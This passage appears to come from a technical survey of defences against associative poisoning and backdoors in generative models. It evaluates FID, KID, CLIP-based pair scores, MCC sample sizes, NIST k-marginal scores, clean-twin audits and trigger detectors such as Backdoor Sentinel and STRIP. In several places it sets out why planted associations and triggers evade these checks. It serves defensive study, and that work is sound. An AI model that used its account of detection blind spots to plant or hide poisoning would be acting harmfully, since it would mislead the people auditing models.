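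**FID is biased upward in small samples.** If the features in the two-feature example were unrelated, they would still be slightly correlated by chance in any finite sample, and this correlation would differ between the reference and generated sets. With $N$ images in each set, this difference adds about $1/N$ to FID per pair of features on average. That is only 0.0001 for 10,000 images, but 2,048 features form about 2.1 million pairs. If the features were all independent with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect generator would get an FID of roughly 210 with 10,000 images and 42 with 50,000.

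The real bias is much smaller because Inception's numbers are strongly correlated and vary less. StyleGAN2 scored 2.94 with 50,000 images, so the bias must be smaller. It still has the same direction, so two scores are comparable only if they come from equal numbers of images.

Using equal numbers of images removes most of the bias but not the random variation. In the same idealised case, the perfect generator's score would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.2 at 10,000 images and 0.04 at 50,000. Raising one correlation from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.136 to the score. If the two models were otherwise identical, this difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation at 10,000 images but probably detectable at 50,000. This kind of score is poorly suited to the small trusted datasets that a defender is most likely to have. With 2,048 or fewer reference images, the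 estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions, whatever the true distribution.

**Sampling settings also affect FID.** Lee and Kim scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 against COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. More denoising steps improved ImageReward, an automatic score for the quality of individual pictures, but worsened FID. Raising the guidance scale, which makes the model follow the prompt more closely, had both effects too.

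They traced the increase by splitting FID into contributions from separate directions in Inception's feature space. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the contribution is the average squared distance that points move along $w$ when one cloud turns into the other:

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\right)^2\right],$$

where $T(x)$ is the place to which the point $x$ moves. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the contributions add up to FID.

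At 50 steps the model had an FID of 14.6. One direction in feature space accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. The first direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object, and the model's pictures were simpler than those in COCO. About two thirds of the rise in FID between 15 and 50 steps came from this direction. Any effect of an association between two facial features on FID would be mixed with the effects of broad differences like this one.

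Changes in these contributions can also offset each other. In the same experiment, the combined contribution of the roughly 440 leading directions rose by 1.62 times the net increase in FID, while that of the remaining directions fell by 0.62 times the net increase. A small change in FID can therefore result from larger changes that mostly cancel, which is one way poisoned data could leave FID flat or even lower it.

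The decomposition might be more useful to a defender than the total. The defender could look for a direction whose contribution is unusually large in the suspect model compared with a similar clean model, then inspect the pictures at either end of it. This would still require a clean model and a clean reference, but it could point to a property that nobody had thought to label. Lee and Kim did not try this on poisoned generators.

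Inception's training on ImageNet also limits FID. Mohus and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet may miss what matters in specialised fields such as medical imaging. ImageNet's classes include lipstick and sunglasses but not high cheekbones. ImageNet's influence showed even in the COCO experiment, where the third-largest direction matched none of Lee and Kim's photographic concepts, such as brightness or clutter, but lined up with ImageNet's food classes, including Dungeness crab and mashed potato. In chest X-rays, a diagnosis may change Inception's 2,048 numbers very little, and FID can't detect an association between two properties that those numbers don't reflect.

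### Do other scores do better?

One remedy is to keep the formula and replace the network. DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled images and CLIP on captioned images, so neither depends on ImageNet's list of classes. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2, the leading direction still ran from cluttered to simple pictures, but it accounted for 14.0% of the distance instead of 24.0%.

With CLIP, ProjectedGAN dropped from fifth to seventh among the eight generators that Kim and colleagues tested, which better fits its poor handling of feature pairs. That may be luck, because the same CLIP-based distance ranked latent diffusion with 50 steps last, although it was third best at reproducing pairs. A different network can make a score more sensitive to a particular feature, and it makes sense to use one trained on medical images for medical images, but the overall score still doesn't test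 for associations between features.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps Inception and replaces the formula. It measures how similar images are within each set and between the sets, using

$$k(x,y)=\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\right)^3,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the features of two images and $d$ is 2,048. The score is the average similarity within the reference set, plus that within the generated set, minus twice the average similarity between them. The standard estimate of KID has no sample-size bias, which is a real advantage for a defender with few clean images.

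KID is probably worse than FID at detecting a single changed association. Expanding the cube shows that KID adds up squared differences in the average features, weighted by $3/d$, in the average products of two features, weighted by only $3/d^2$, and in the average products of three, weighted by $1/d^3$. If the features are independent, with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1, raising one correlation from 0 to 0.5 changes KID as much as moving one average by 0.016 standard deviations. For FID, the equivalent shift was 0.37. In the table by Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, KID ranked the four generators in the same order as FID.

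CMMD combines the two changes, using CLIP's features and a kernel comparison like KID's, though with a different kernel. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Lee and Kim cite their finding that stronger distortion of an image can sometimes improve FID. That is a good reason to prefer CMMD for judging image quality. To test separately whether CMMD responds to a planted association, a defender could build a clean set and a poisoned one from labelled photographs.

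#### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image in the network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. The two measures are meant to distinguish a model that makes unrealistic pictures from one that makes realistic pictures without enough variety.

Precision and recall are poorly suited to detecting associative poisoning because they depend mainly on which kinds of picture occur, and much less on how often. A man with high cheekbones looks like many real men in CelebA, so a generator that makes three times as many of them loses no precision. Recall would fall only if some combination of features became so rare that real examples had no generated neighbour. This could happen in the most extreme version of the attack, which removes all men without high cheekbones. They make up 29% of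 the clean set, so recall against that set might drop a lot. A weaker attack would leave some of them in, and recall might not change. ProjectedGAN had the highest recall of the eight generators even though it produced babies with beards.

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) criticised precision and recall on more basic grounds. The scores failed to show when two distributions were identical, and a few outliers could distort them. Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage as replacements.

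*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) then tested density, coverage and ten other scores of this family, but not FID or KID, on artificial data with known right answers. All twelve scores failed the check most relevant here, in which the real and synthetic data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others. The paper suggests that they failed because nearly all of them rely on ordinary straight-line distance, in which one dimension among many hardly counts. The two that came closest to passing used a network that had learned its features from the same real data. A changed association would presumably be harder still to detect, since no single dimension differs at all.

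Every score also depended on dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 data points. None was suitable for deciding whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another model. Density, one of the scores, is normally best near 1 but rose to about 200 for some badly mismatched data.

These are toy distributions, and a score doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Räisä and colleagues accept the second point, but argue that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. These objections have some force for people who develop generators, because they mostly want to know which of two models is better. A defender with a single suspect model needs to judge its fidelity in absolute terms, and the difference may involve only two features out of thousands.

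## Testing which features occur together

A defender can measure associations between features one pair at a time, so that a change in how two features occur together isn't hidden among thousands of other features. If the pictures have yes/no labels, the MCC of each pair is enough. Kim and colleagues proposed a score that needs no labels, the paired-attribute divergence (PaD), and tested it on photographs in which they had reversed a single association.

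### Feature scores from CLIP

PaD takes its features from CLIP, which turns a picture or a phrase into a vector. The vectors for a bearded face and the word "beard" should point in similar directions. The raw similarities fall in a narrow range, so Kim and colleagues measure the directions from the centre of each group:

$$\text{HCS}(x,a)=100\,\cos\big(E_I(x)-C_I,\;E_T(a)-C_T\big).$$

Here $E_I(x)$ is the vector for picture $x$, $E_T(a)$ is the vector for phrase $a$, $C_I$ is the average over the reference pictures and $C_T$ is the average over all the phrases on the list. They call the result the Heterogeneous CLIPScore (HCS). Comparing two image sets then takes four steps:

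1. List $M$ features as words or phrases. Kim and colleagues mostly used 20.
2. Compute the HCS of every picture for every feature.
3. For each set, estimate how the scores for each feature are distributed, and how the scores for each pair of features are jointly distributed.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets' distributions,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds,$$

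which is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they separate.

The single-attribute divergence (SaD) is the average of this quantity over the $M$ features. PaD is the average over the $M(M-1)/2$ pairs.

PaD can change when one feature becomes rarer as well as when the association between features changes, because both alter the joint distribution. Kim and colleagues took two sets of 50,000 CelebA faces, each with about 3,300 people wearing eyeglasses, and cut that number to 1,000 in one set. SaD rose from 0.63 to 1.54, and PaD rose from 3.42 to 5.66. A high PaD therefore suggests a changed association only if SaD is unchanged.

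### Reversing the link between sex and eyeglasses

To test PaD, Kim and colleagues drew three sets of 10,000 CelebA faces. Only men wear eyeglasses in two of the sets, and only women do in the third. All three have the same numbers of men, of women and of people with eyeglasses.

| Sets compared | SaD, average of all features | PaD, average of all pairs | PaD, men and eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
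| Same link in both | 1.52 | 6.14 | 5.68 |
| Link reversed in one | 1.51 | 9.60 | 251.34 |

SaD is an average over 20 features, so it could hide a change in one of them, but it probably didn't here. If the value for eyeglasses had risen tenfold from a typical 1.5, SaD would have risen to about 2.2.

With PaD, the value for men and eyeglasses rose 44-fold, while the average over all 190 pairs rose by only 56%, so a defender should look at the individual pairs, starting with the largest. That pair accounts for a little over a third of the total increase. Most of the rest presumably comes from pairs that combine eyeglasses with features that differ between men and women, such as lipstick. One planted link can thus make several pairs look suspicious, and the feature they share is a good place to start looking.

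The reversal was about as large as the strongest shift that Mohus and colleagues planted. If 42% of the people in each set are men and 6.65% of all faces have eyeglasses, as in CelebA, the MCC falls from 0.31 to -0.23, a change of 0.54. The change for cheekbones and sex on Diffusion-GAN was 0.58. But eyeglasses are among the easiest features to recognise, and the test used photographs. A link with high cheekbones in generated faces would probably be much harder to detect with PaD, which Kim and colleagues did not test on poisoned generators.

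### A repetition with a different result

Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper on RA-CLIPScore, a replacement for HCS. For each feature, RA-CLIPScore compares the picture with two phrases, one for the feature's presence and one for its absence, so the result doesn't depend on which other features are on the list. It also scores small patches separately, which helps with local details such as eyeglasses. Lu's team fitted bell curves to the scores instead of using Kim and colleagues' more flexible estimate. Lu's team also ran HCS through the same procedure for comparison.

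| Measure | Same link in both | Link reversed in one |
|---|---|---|
| RA-CLIPScore: SaD, eyeglasses | 4.52 | 693.97 |
| RA-CLIPScore: SaD, other features | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| RA-CLIPScore: PaD | 2.80 | 79.00 |
| HCS: SaD, eyeglasses | 3.89 | 93.86 |
| HCS: SaD, other features | 3.43 | 5.94 |
| HCS: PaD | 20.97 | 54.98 |

If equal numbers of people wore eyeglasses in every set, the single-feature score for eyeglasses should hardly have changed. But it jumped from 4.52 to 693.97, which Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues count as a strength because only the eyeglasses score jumped.

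They don't say that they matched those numbers, and the results suggest that they didn't. With HCS, their single-feature value for eyeglasses rose 24-fold. From a typical starting value, such a rise would have more than doubled the SaD average in the original experiment, but that average stayed the same. The numbers would be unequal if they simply left women with eyeglasses out of two sets and men with eyeglasses out of the third, since eyeglasses are more common among the men in CelebA. The share of men was probably about equal, because the average RA-CLIPScore value for the 19 other features, which include sex, lipstick and heavy makeup, did not change.

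Alternatively, the numbers may have matched, but RA-CLIPScore may score the same eyeglasses differently on men and women, which would make the changed association look like a changed frequency.

Either way, the rise in PaD says little about detecting associations. The divergence for a pair can never be smaller than the divergence for either of its features alone:

$$\text{KL}(\text{pair})=\text{KL}(\text{eyeglasses})+\text{KL}(\text{other feature, given eyeglasses}),$$

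and neither term on the right can be negative. Eyeglasses belong to 19 of the 190 pairs, so each of those 19 has a value of at least 693.97. Together they contribute at least 69.4 to an average of 79.00. Nearly nine tenths of the final PaD thus follows from the change in eyeglasses alone, which the single-feature score had already found. The original experiment remains the better evidence that PaD can find something that single-feature checks miss.

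### Weaknesses of CLIP-based scores

HCS fails completely in the case where a defender would most like to use it, with just two named features. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues prove this in a few lines. With two phrases $p$ and $q$, the centre $C_T$ lies exactly halfway between their vectors, so

$$E_T(p)-C_T=\tfrac12\big(E_T(p)-E_T(q)\big)=-\big(E_T(q)-C_T\big).$$

When a list has only two features, they point in opposite directions whatever they mean, so each picture's score for one is minus its score for the other. The correlation between them is therefore always -1, in both clean and poisoned sets. A longer list weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. When Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues dropped "long hair" from a list of six features, the score for "short hair" fell almost to zero.

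RA-CLIPScore avoids this problem, but it is only slightly better than the alternatives at recognising features in CelebA. With irrelevant phrases such as "giraffe" and "sofa" on the list, its accuracy was 79.75%, against 79.30% for HCS and 79.44% for the plain CLIP score. Adjusting the prompts with 1,000 labelled pictures raised it to 87.46%. A classifier trained for the purpose will usually be more accurate still, so a defender who has labels is better off training one and using CLIP only for features without labels.

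The wording of the prompts also affects the rankings. Across four versions of the presence and absence phrases, eyeglasses always ranked as the most changed feature, but the rankings further down agreed only moderately. The difference between a pair ranked fifth and one ranked fifteenth therefore may not mean much.

PaD also needs many images because it estimates a joint distribution for each pair. Kim and colleagues found that its values began to settle at 30,000 images and became more stable above 50,000. The MCC is a single number and needs far fewer images.

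### The cost of checking every pair

Mohus and colleagues doubt that a defender could check every pair at all. They imagine a simple detector for each of their three levels of tampering, which compares a dataset of $N$ samples and $M$ features with stored facts about the clean version:

| Level | What the detector has to know | Time grows with | Storage grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of samples | $N$ | constant |
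| 1 | Marginal frequency of each feature | $NM$ | $M$ |
| 2 | Joint frequencies of each pair | $NM^2$ | $M^2$ |

They write that the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of features, and conclude that such a detector is infeasible in practice. But their own formulas give quadratic growth. Doubling the number of features produces about four times as many pairs, and CelebA's 40 features form only 780 pairs.

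The labels form a matrix $L$ of zeros and ones, with a row for each picture and a column for each feature. For every pair of features, the product $L^{\top}L$ contains the number of pictures that have both, and its diagonal contains the single-feature counts. Every MCC follows from these counts. For the 121,599 training pictures in the CelebA experiments, the product takes about 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in around a second. Labelling the pictures takes much longer, but a defender who counts single features has already done that.

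The number of combinations grows exponentially only with the number of features combined. Forty features form 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four, and there are about 1.1 trillion ways to answer all 40 yes/no questions. Even Mohus and colleagues seem to accept that checking pairs is practical, since the defence they propose later in the paper begins by measuring the association of every labelled pair.

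Researchers already measure which features occur together for other purposes. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) measured the association for all 21 pairs of seven CelebA features in 170,000 generated images. *DIMCIM* (2025) did something similar for a text-to-image model, where the prompt supplies one half of the pair, so one can ask for a bowl and count how many of the bowls are ceramic. Across all the object-feature pairs it tested, the scores for the generated images had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the training images. The match was imperfect even without tampering. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training data, but the model did not produce them when the prompt mentioned a bird without specifying that it was flying.

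### How many images the check needs

Suppose that a defender knows that the MCC of a pair should be $r_0$ and wants to notice if it is really $r_1$. A standard method, Fisher's z, first converts each correlation $r$ to

$$z(r)=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The converted value has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ in a sample of $n$ images, whatever the correlation. The number of images needed is then

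$$n=\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{z(r_1)-z(r_0)}\right)^2+3,$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power.

On Diffusion-GAN, poisoning raised the average MCC for an open mouth and lipstick from 0.131 to 0.483. The converted values are 0.132 and 0.527, so a defender who chose this pair in advance needs about 53 labelled images. A defender who tests all 780 pairs has to divide the 5% significance level by 780 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.00 and the number of images to about 153.

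The same calculation for each of the six poisoned cases gives:

| Feature pair | Generator | Images, one named pair | Images, 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones / male | Diffusion-GAN | 24 | 66 |
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 53 | 153 |
| Vanilla extract / baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 101 | 297 |
| High cheekbones / male | DDPM-IP | 157 | 463 |
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | DDPM-IP | 230 | 680 |
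| Olive oil / eggs | Diffusion-GAN | 11,200 | 33,500 |

Classifiers produced the MCCs behind this table, so the numbers already allow for labelling errors, provided the defender's classifier is about as good.

These numbers are approximate. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* that the standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ assumes normally distributed quantities, which yes/no features are not, so they derive the error from the four cells of the table instead. When each feature appears in half the images, the variance of the MCC is about $(1-\text{MCC}^2)/n$, which raises the 53 and 153 images to about 58 and 178. The correction can be larger for rare features.

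#### Variation between models

A much bigger problem is that the formula assumes every clean generator has an MCC of exactly 0.131. The MCC varies between generators trained with different random seeds, and for this pair of features it seems to vary a lot. Mohus and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for the change in the pair's MCC. With ten clean and ten poisoned models, this means the clean model had the higher MCC in eight or nine of the 100 possible pairings of a clean model with a poisoned one.

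If the values in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an overlap of that size implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 between seeds. The average planted shift, 0.35, is only about twice that. A defender with one suspect model, unlimited images and perfect knowledge of how clean models vary would catch the poisoned model only about half the time when testing one named pair at the 5% level. With the stricter threshold for 780 pairs, the defender would catch it about one time in fifty.

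**The training set doesn't have this problem**, because errors in its counts come only from sampling and labels. With 121,599 pictures and a known baseline, a defender could detect a change of about 0.014 in any of the 780 MCCs with 80% power. For two features that each appear in half the pictures, this change corresponds to replacing about 0.7% of the set. In the experiment that varied the attacker's share, the smallest change that significantly affected the output was probably between 5% and 10%.

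### Natural, unlabelled and higher-order associations

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence that uses no baseline. It flags the pairs of features with the most extreme associations, then resamples or relabels the data to make the features in each pair independent. In a collection of faces, the most extreme associations would include ordinary ones, such as lipstick with makeup or beards with men. The planted link between cheekbones and sex on DDPM-IP, with an MCC of 0.161, would not stand out among them. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, several of the 21 pairs had strong associations that nobody had planted.

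The method would also miss an association that an attacker had erased, and making the flagged pairs independent would remove true relationships from the data. Mohus and colleagues recognise that natural associations can be stronger than planted ones, and suggest adding a small trusted dataset or having an expert review the top pairs. The trusted dataset seems more useful, since it would let the defender look for pairs whose association has changed instead of pairs whose association is strong.

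CLIP is useful for features that nobody has labelled, because adding one takes only a phrase. A list of 1,000 phrases gives 499,500 pairs, but this raises the number of images required by the formula above only from 153 to about 247, because the threshold rises very slowly with the number of tests. The list itself is hard to write. Kim and colleagues generated theirs automatically by running the captioning model BLIP on the reference pictures and keeping the most frequent words. That works well for evaluating generators, but the list will miss properties that captions rarely mention, and some visual properties are hard to put into words at all.

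Checking features in pairs can miss an association among three. For example, eyeglasses, hats and smiles might each appear in half of a set of face pictures. If every face has either none or exactly two of the three, each pair has an MCC of 0 and looks unrelated. But anyone who knows whether two of the features are present can predict the third with certainty.

Kim and colleagues found that PaD can also be computed for triples of features and that its values are stable above about 40,000 images. In their example, the three worst triples each contained at least one of the worst pairs, so checking pairs would have revealed the same problems. This suggests that checking pairs may be enough to find a generator's ordinary mistakes, but a planted association need not follow the same pattern. The multi-feature attack that Mohus and colleagues describe would change the pair statistics, because it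 strengthens the association within each targeted pair.

Testing combinations much larger than triples isn't practical. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially and no realistic sample can cover them all. It instead chooses a few important features for each kind of object. A defender can likewise test triples only for features whose misuse would do harm, such as a diagnosis together with age and sex.

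### Joint frequencies in synthetic tables

Checking joint frequencies is already routine for synthetic tables, such as artificial census records. Every column has a name and a list of possible values, so unlabelled features are much less of a concern than with images. NIST uses a measure called the k-marginal score. For a set of $k$ columns, it takes the share of records with each combination of values in the real data and in the synthetic data, and adds up the absolute differences. With $\bar d$ as the average of these sums over many sets of columns,

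$$\text{score}=1000\left(1-\frac{\bar d}{2}\right).$$

A score of 1,000 means that all the shares match. With $k=1$ the score compares marginal frequencies, and with $k=2$ it compares pairs.

Eyeglasses and hats are each equally common in the two invented sets of 1,000 portraits, so the score for single columns is 1,000. But the four joint counts each differ by 80, or 0.08 of the set, so the differences sum to 0.32 and the score for the pair is 840.

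Associative poisoning changes each of the four cells by $\varepsilon$, so the pair's score falls by $2000\,\varepsilon$. In the worked example with cheekbones and sex, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.29, the score would drop from 1,000 to 420. If the other pairs' scores stayed the same, the average over all 780 pairs would fall by less than one point. As with PaD, a defender can learn much more from the scores of individual pairs than from the average.

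*SDNist*, the paper on NIST's software for this score, reports that the score distinguished well between competing methods in a NIST challenge on privacy-preserving synthetic data. In an example on PyPI, the index of Python packages, the software scored 20,000 census records in about four seconds. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sdnist* lists a baseline from sub-samples of the real data as a later addition. This baseline would be valuable to a defender because a random part of the real data never matches the whole exactly, so its score indicates how many points can be lost to sampling error alone.

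NIST built the k-marginal score to judge how well privacy methods preserve the statistics of the original records. Its *CRC Research Acceleration Bundle* includes an archive of datasets made with such methods and a notebook for analysing their k-marginal scores. Privacy methods distort joint frequencies on purpose, so the archive and notebook could help a defender learn how far those frequencies move when nobody has tampered with the data.

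The same software has a Higher Order Conjunction score, which tests larger sets of columns by counting the records that satisfy randomly chosen conditions on them. Random sampling is sensible because there are so many combinations, and it should reveal a synthesiser that handles many of them badly. It is much less likely to include the one combination that an attacker has changed.

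## Why a clean model for comparison is usually missing

Most of the evidence on associative poisoning comes from comparing groups of models. A researcher who plants an association can train ten clean generators and ten poisoned ones and see whether the groups differ. A defender normally has one suspect model and nothing to compare it with. A measurement from that model alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because measurements can vary widely between copies of the same generator. The frequency of high cheekbones, for example, ranged from 6% to 51% across twenty copies of one generator.

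Mohus and colleagues use this shortage to defend their claim that the attack is stealthy. They count the attack as stealthy if the clean and poisoned groups do not differ significantly in feature frequencies, average colours or FID. Where the groups did differ, as they did in FID in half of the yes/no cases, Mohus and colleagues reply that a real target would probably have no clean models for comparison and so would not notice. Each argument is reasonable alone, but together they mean that no result could have counted against stealth. Still, Mohus and colleagues are probably right that a real target would lack clean models.

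### Where a clean twin would have to come from

To train a clean twin, a defender needs clean data, the suspect's training recipe and a lot of computing time.

The hardest part of building a clean model is getting clean data. If the defender has a training set at all, it is usually the suspect one, and a second model trained on it would learn the same planted association. The two models would then agree, which might look reassuring. A defender who had both the suspect set and a clean version could compare the two sets directly, which takes less work and is far more sensitive than comparing models. A clean model is therefore most useful to someone who has a suspect model without its data, but that person has to guess what the data should have looked like.

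Downloaded models often come without a full training recipe either, and the recipe can change the MCC even when the training data are the same. The clean Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP models were trained on the same CelebA pictures, but the average MCC between an open mouth and lipstick was 0.131 for Diffusion-GAN and 0.018 for DDPM-IP. A defender who compared a clean Diffusion-GAN model with clean DDPM-IP models would see a gap of 0.113 without any tampering, which is more than half the shift that poisoning caused in DDPM-IP.

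### What clean twins cost

Suppose that a defender does have the data and the recipe, trains $k$ clean twins and measures the MCC of one pair of features in every model. If the suspect is clean too, it is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the ranking. The probability that it comes top by chance is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is the smallest one-sided p-value that a rank test can give, however extreme the suspect's MCC is. With the ten clean models from the published experiments, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or about 0.09. A defender who borrowed all ten still could not reach the 5% level against a single suspect. Mohus and colleagues could get much smaller p-values because they also had ten poisoned models.

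To reach p = 0.05, the defender needs 19 twins. Each model in those experiments took four to eight days on one graphics card (GPU), which gives these costs:

| Test | Clean twins needed | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| One named pair, change in one direction | 19 | 76–152 |
| One named pair, change in either direction | 39 | 156–312 |
| All 780 pairs, change in either direction | 31,199 | about 125,000–250,000 |

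The work in the last row would take one graphics card more than 300 years. The same twins are used for every pair, but each pair has to pass the stricter threshold for 780 tests. These times are for pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels.

A comparison with 19 twins can give a significant result, but it often won't. For the mouth and lipstick pair on Diffusion-GAN, the planted shift was about twice the estimated standard deviation between seeds. If the values are normally distributed, a poisoned model would beat all 19 twins only a little more than half the time.

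A defender who assumes the twins' MCCs are normally distributed can use fewer twins. With five, the suspect's MCC must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations above their average to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Five twins take 20 to 40 GPU-days and would catch the same poisoning about 40% of the time. But five values are too few to check the assumption, which matters most at the very strict thresholds needed for 780 pairs.

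### An audit with seven clean models

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) compares poisoned and clean versions of another kind of generative model, the world model. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after a given action, and a separate controller uses its predictions to decide what a robot should do. The attacker in the study controls only the released model file. The victim supplies the controller, data, goals and tests, all of them clean. When a trigger appears in the camera image, the controller takes an action the attacker chose.

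A poisoned model may perform normally when the trigger is absent. On a simulated walking task, controllers trained with the poisoned model scored 961 on average, compared with 958 for the clean model, but the poisoned model's score fell to 42 with the trigger in view. On a four-legged walking task, the poisoned model scored 519 even without the trigger, compared with 697 for the clean model, but a victim would have to know the clean score to recognise 519 as low.

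The audit compared four poisoned models with seven independently trained clean ones on clean data. The table gives each group's median, with the middle half of the values in brackets.

| Measure | Poisoned (4 models) | Clean (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (MSE, thousandths) | 1.026 (0.896–1.789) | 0.865 (0.764–0.945) |
| Reconstruction quality (PSNR) | 29.90 (28.30–30.56) | 30.63 (30.26–31.18) |
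| One-step prediction error (MSE, thousandths) | 2.258 (1.963–3.644) | 2.010 (1.781–2.166) |
| One-step prediction quality (PSNR) | 26.47 (25.01–27.14) | 26.97 (26.65–27.50) |
| Gap between predicted and observed state (KL) | 19.36 (17.31–25.15) | 17.24 (15.76–18.28) |

Lower is better except for PSNR, which is the same error on a reversed logarithmic scale, so the table really contains three measurements.

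Three of the four poisoned models fell within normal clean variation on every measure, and one clearly stood out. The poisoned group's median is worse in every row, but this doesn't by itself show that poisoning usually does damage. With only four models, the medians and quartiles are enough to work out the individual values, and the reconstruction errors must have been about 0.64, 0.98, 1.07 and 3.9. The highest is more than four times the clean median, the middle two are slightly above it, and the lowest is below the errors of at least five of the seven clean models. Rejecting models with high errors would therefore catch a clumsy poisoning but could miss a skilful one.

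Four models are too few to show how often poisoning would go undetected by this check. If three of the four pass, the true share could be from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Seven clean models are also too few for a reliable comparison. Ranking one suspect against them cannot give a p-value below 1/8, and a new clean model would fall outside their range about a quarter of the time on any one measure.

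Riaño and colleagues also compared predictions over seven steps, a test that should be more sensitive because small errors build up. The poisoned model's predictions drifted slightly further than the clean model's. The difference was visible only next to a paired clean model, because independently trained clean models differed from each other by about as much.

### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to look for the trigger. Riaño and colleagues adapted DECREE, which searches for a small change to the input that makes the model represent many different images in nearly the same way. Such a change should be easy to find if a backdoor sends every triggered image to one internal state.

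When they gave the search the attacker's chosen state, poisoned models scored between 0.51 and 0.89 and clean ones between 0.03 and 0.20, so any threshold between 0.20 and 0.51 would have separated them. A real defender would not know that state. Without it, poisoned models scored 0.66 to 0.95 and clean ones 0.28 to 0.95 over six searches from different starting points. A score below 0.66 would have pointed to a clean model in this experiment, but a higher one could have come from either.

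Clean models may score highly because they have weaknesses that resemble planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found these natural backdoors in unpoisoned image classifiers, including one in a downloaded model. If world models have them too, a search for triggers will often find a candidate, and the defender will need clean models to judge whether it is unusual.

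Even a defender who has found the right trigger can have trouble interpreting its effect. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, a red patch in the image cut the poisoned model's success rate from 78% to 11% and a clean model's from 81% to 52%. Someone who saw only the clean model's result could easily suspect a backdoor. Riaño and colleagues could rule that out because they knew the attacker's chosen action, and the clean model's actions did not shift towards it.

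### Detectors that need no clean model

Some detectors avoid the problem by comparing the suspect model with itself. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes one for auditors who cannot see a diffusion model's weights but can get logs from the company that runs it. It works as follows:

1. The company runs 500 clean samples through the model and records the noise that the model predicts at each denoising step.
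2. For each step $t$, the auditor computes how much the prediction differs from the one at the neighbouring step, then finds the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this difference over the clean samples.
3. The auditor flags a new prompt if its difference exceeds

$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

at any of the steps checked. The multiplier $k_t$ runs from 2.5, where the clean differences vary most, to 6, where they vary least. This keeps the check sensitive in the noisy early steps without causing many false alarms later.

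The method relies on triggers disturbing the normal course of denoising, which makes the predictions jump. The paper compares it with several other detectors, including NaviT2I, which needs access to the model's neurons, and UFID, which uses only the generated images. These are the shares of prompts that each classified correctly:

| Attack | *Backdoor Sentinel* | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
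| BadT2I, single-token trigger | 93.8% | 91.4% | 50.9% |
| BadT2I, multi-token trigger | 91.2% | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 63.4% | 54.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| Personalised backdoor | 74.9% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Average | 86.1% | 75.1% | 64.5% |

An average accuracy of 86.1% is good for a method that has no access to the weights, but the method would be hard to use on real logs. If it is wrong equally often on clean and triggered prompts, it would raise about 139 false alarms in a log of 1,000 prompts with one triggered prompt. The method also cannot find a trigger that nobody has used yet, because it only tests the prompts in the log.

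Detection does not require a clean model, but the repair method in the same paper uses a second model to generate what a flagged prompt should have produced. The second model does not have to be fully trusted, as long as it behaves normally on that prompt.

Riaño and colleagues tested STRIP, which also uses the suspect model as its own reference. STRIP blends each incoming image with known clean ones and checks whether the model's response stays suspiciously constant. When they applied it to the controller's actions, it detected a patch trigger perfectly but did much worse on a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Applying it to the model's internal representation solved that problem, but it still did no better than chance on a backdoor designed with the check in mind.

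All of these methods depend on the model having two kinds of behaviour. A backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs, so the defender can use that behaviour as a baseline for the rest. Associative poisoning changes the ordinary output. If a defender applied *Backdoor Sentinel* to a generator with a planted link between cheekbones and sex, the 500 clean samples would pass through the altered model, and the link would become part of the baseline. There would also be no trigger to find, so a clean result from a trigger detector is not evidence that the associations are right.

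### Planted patterns and natural ones

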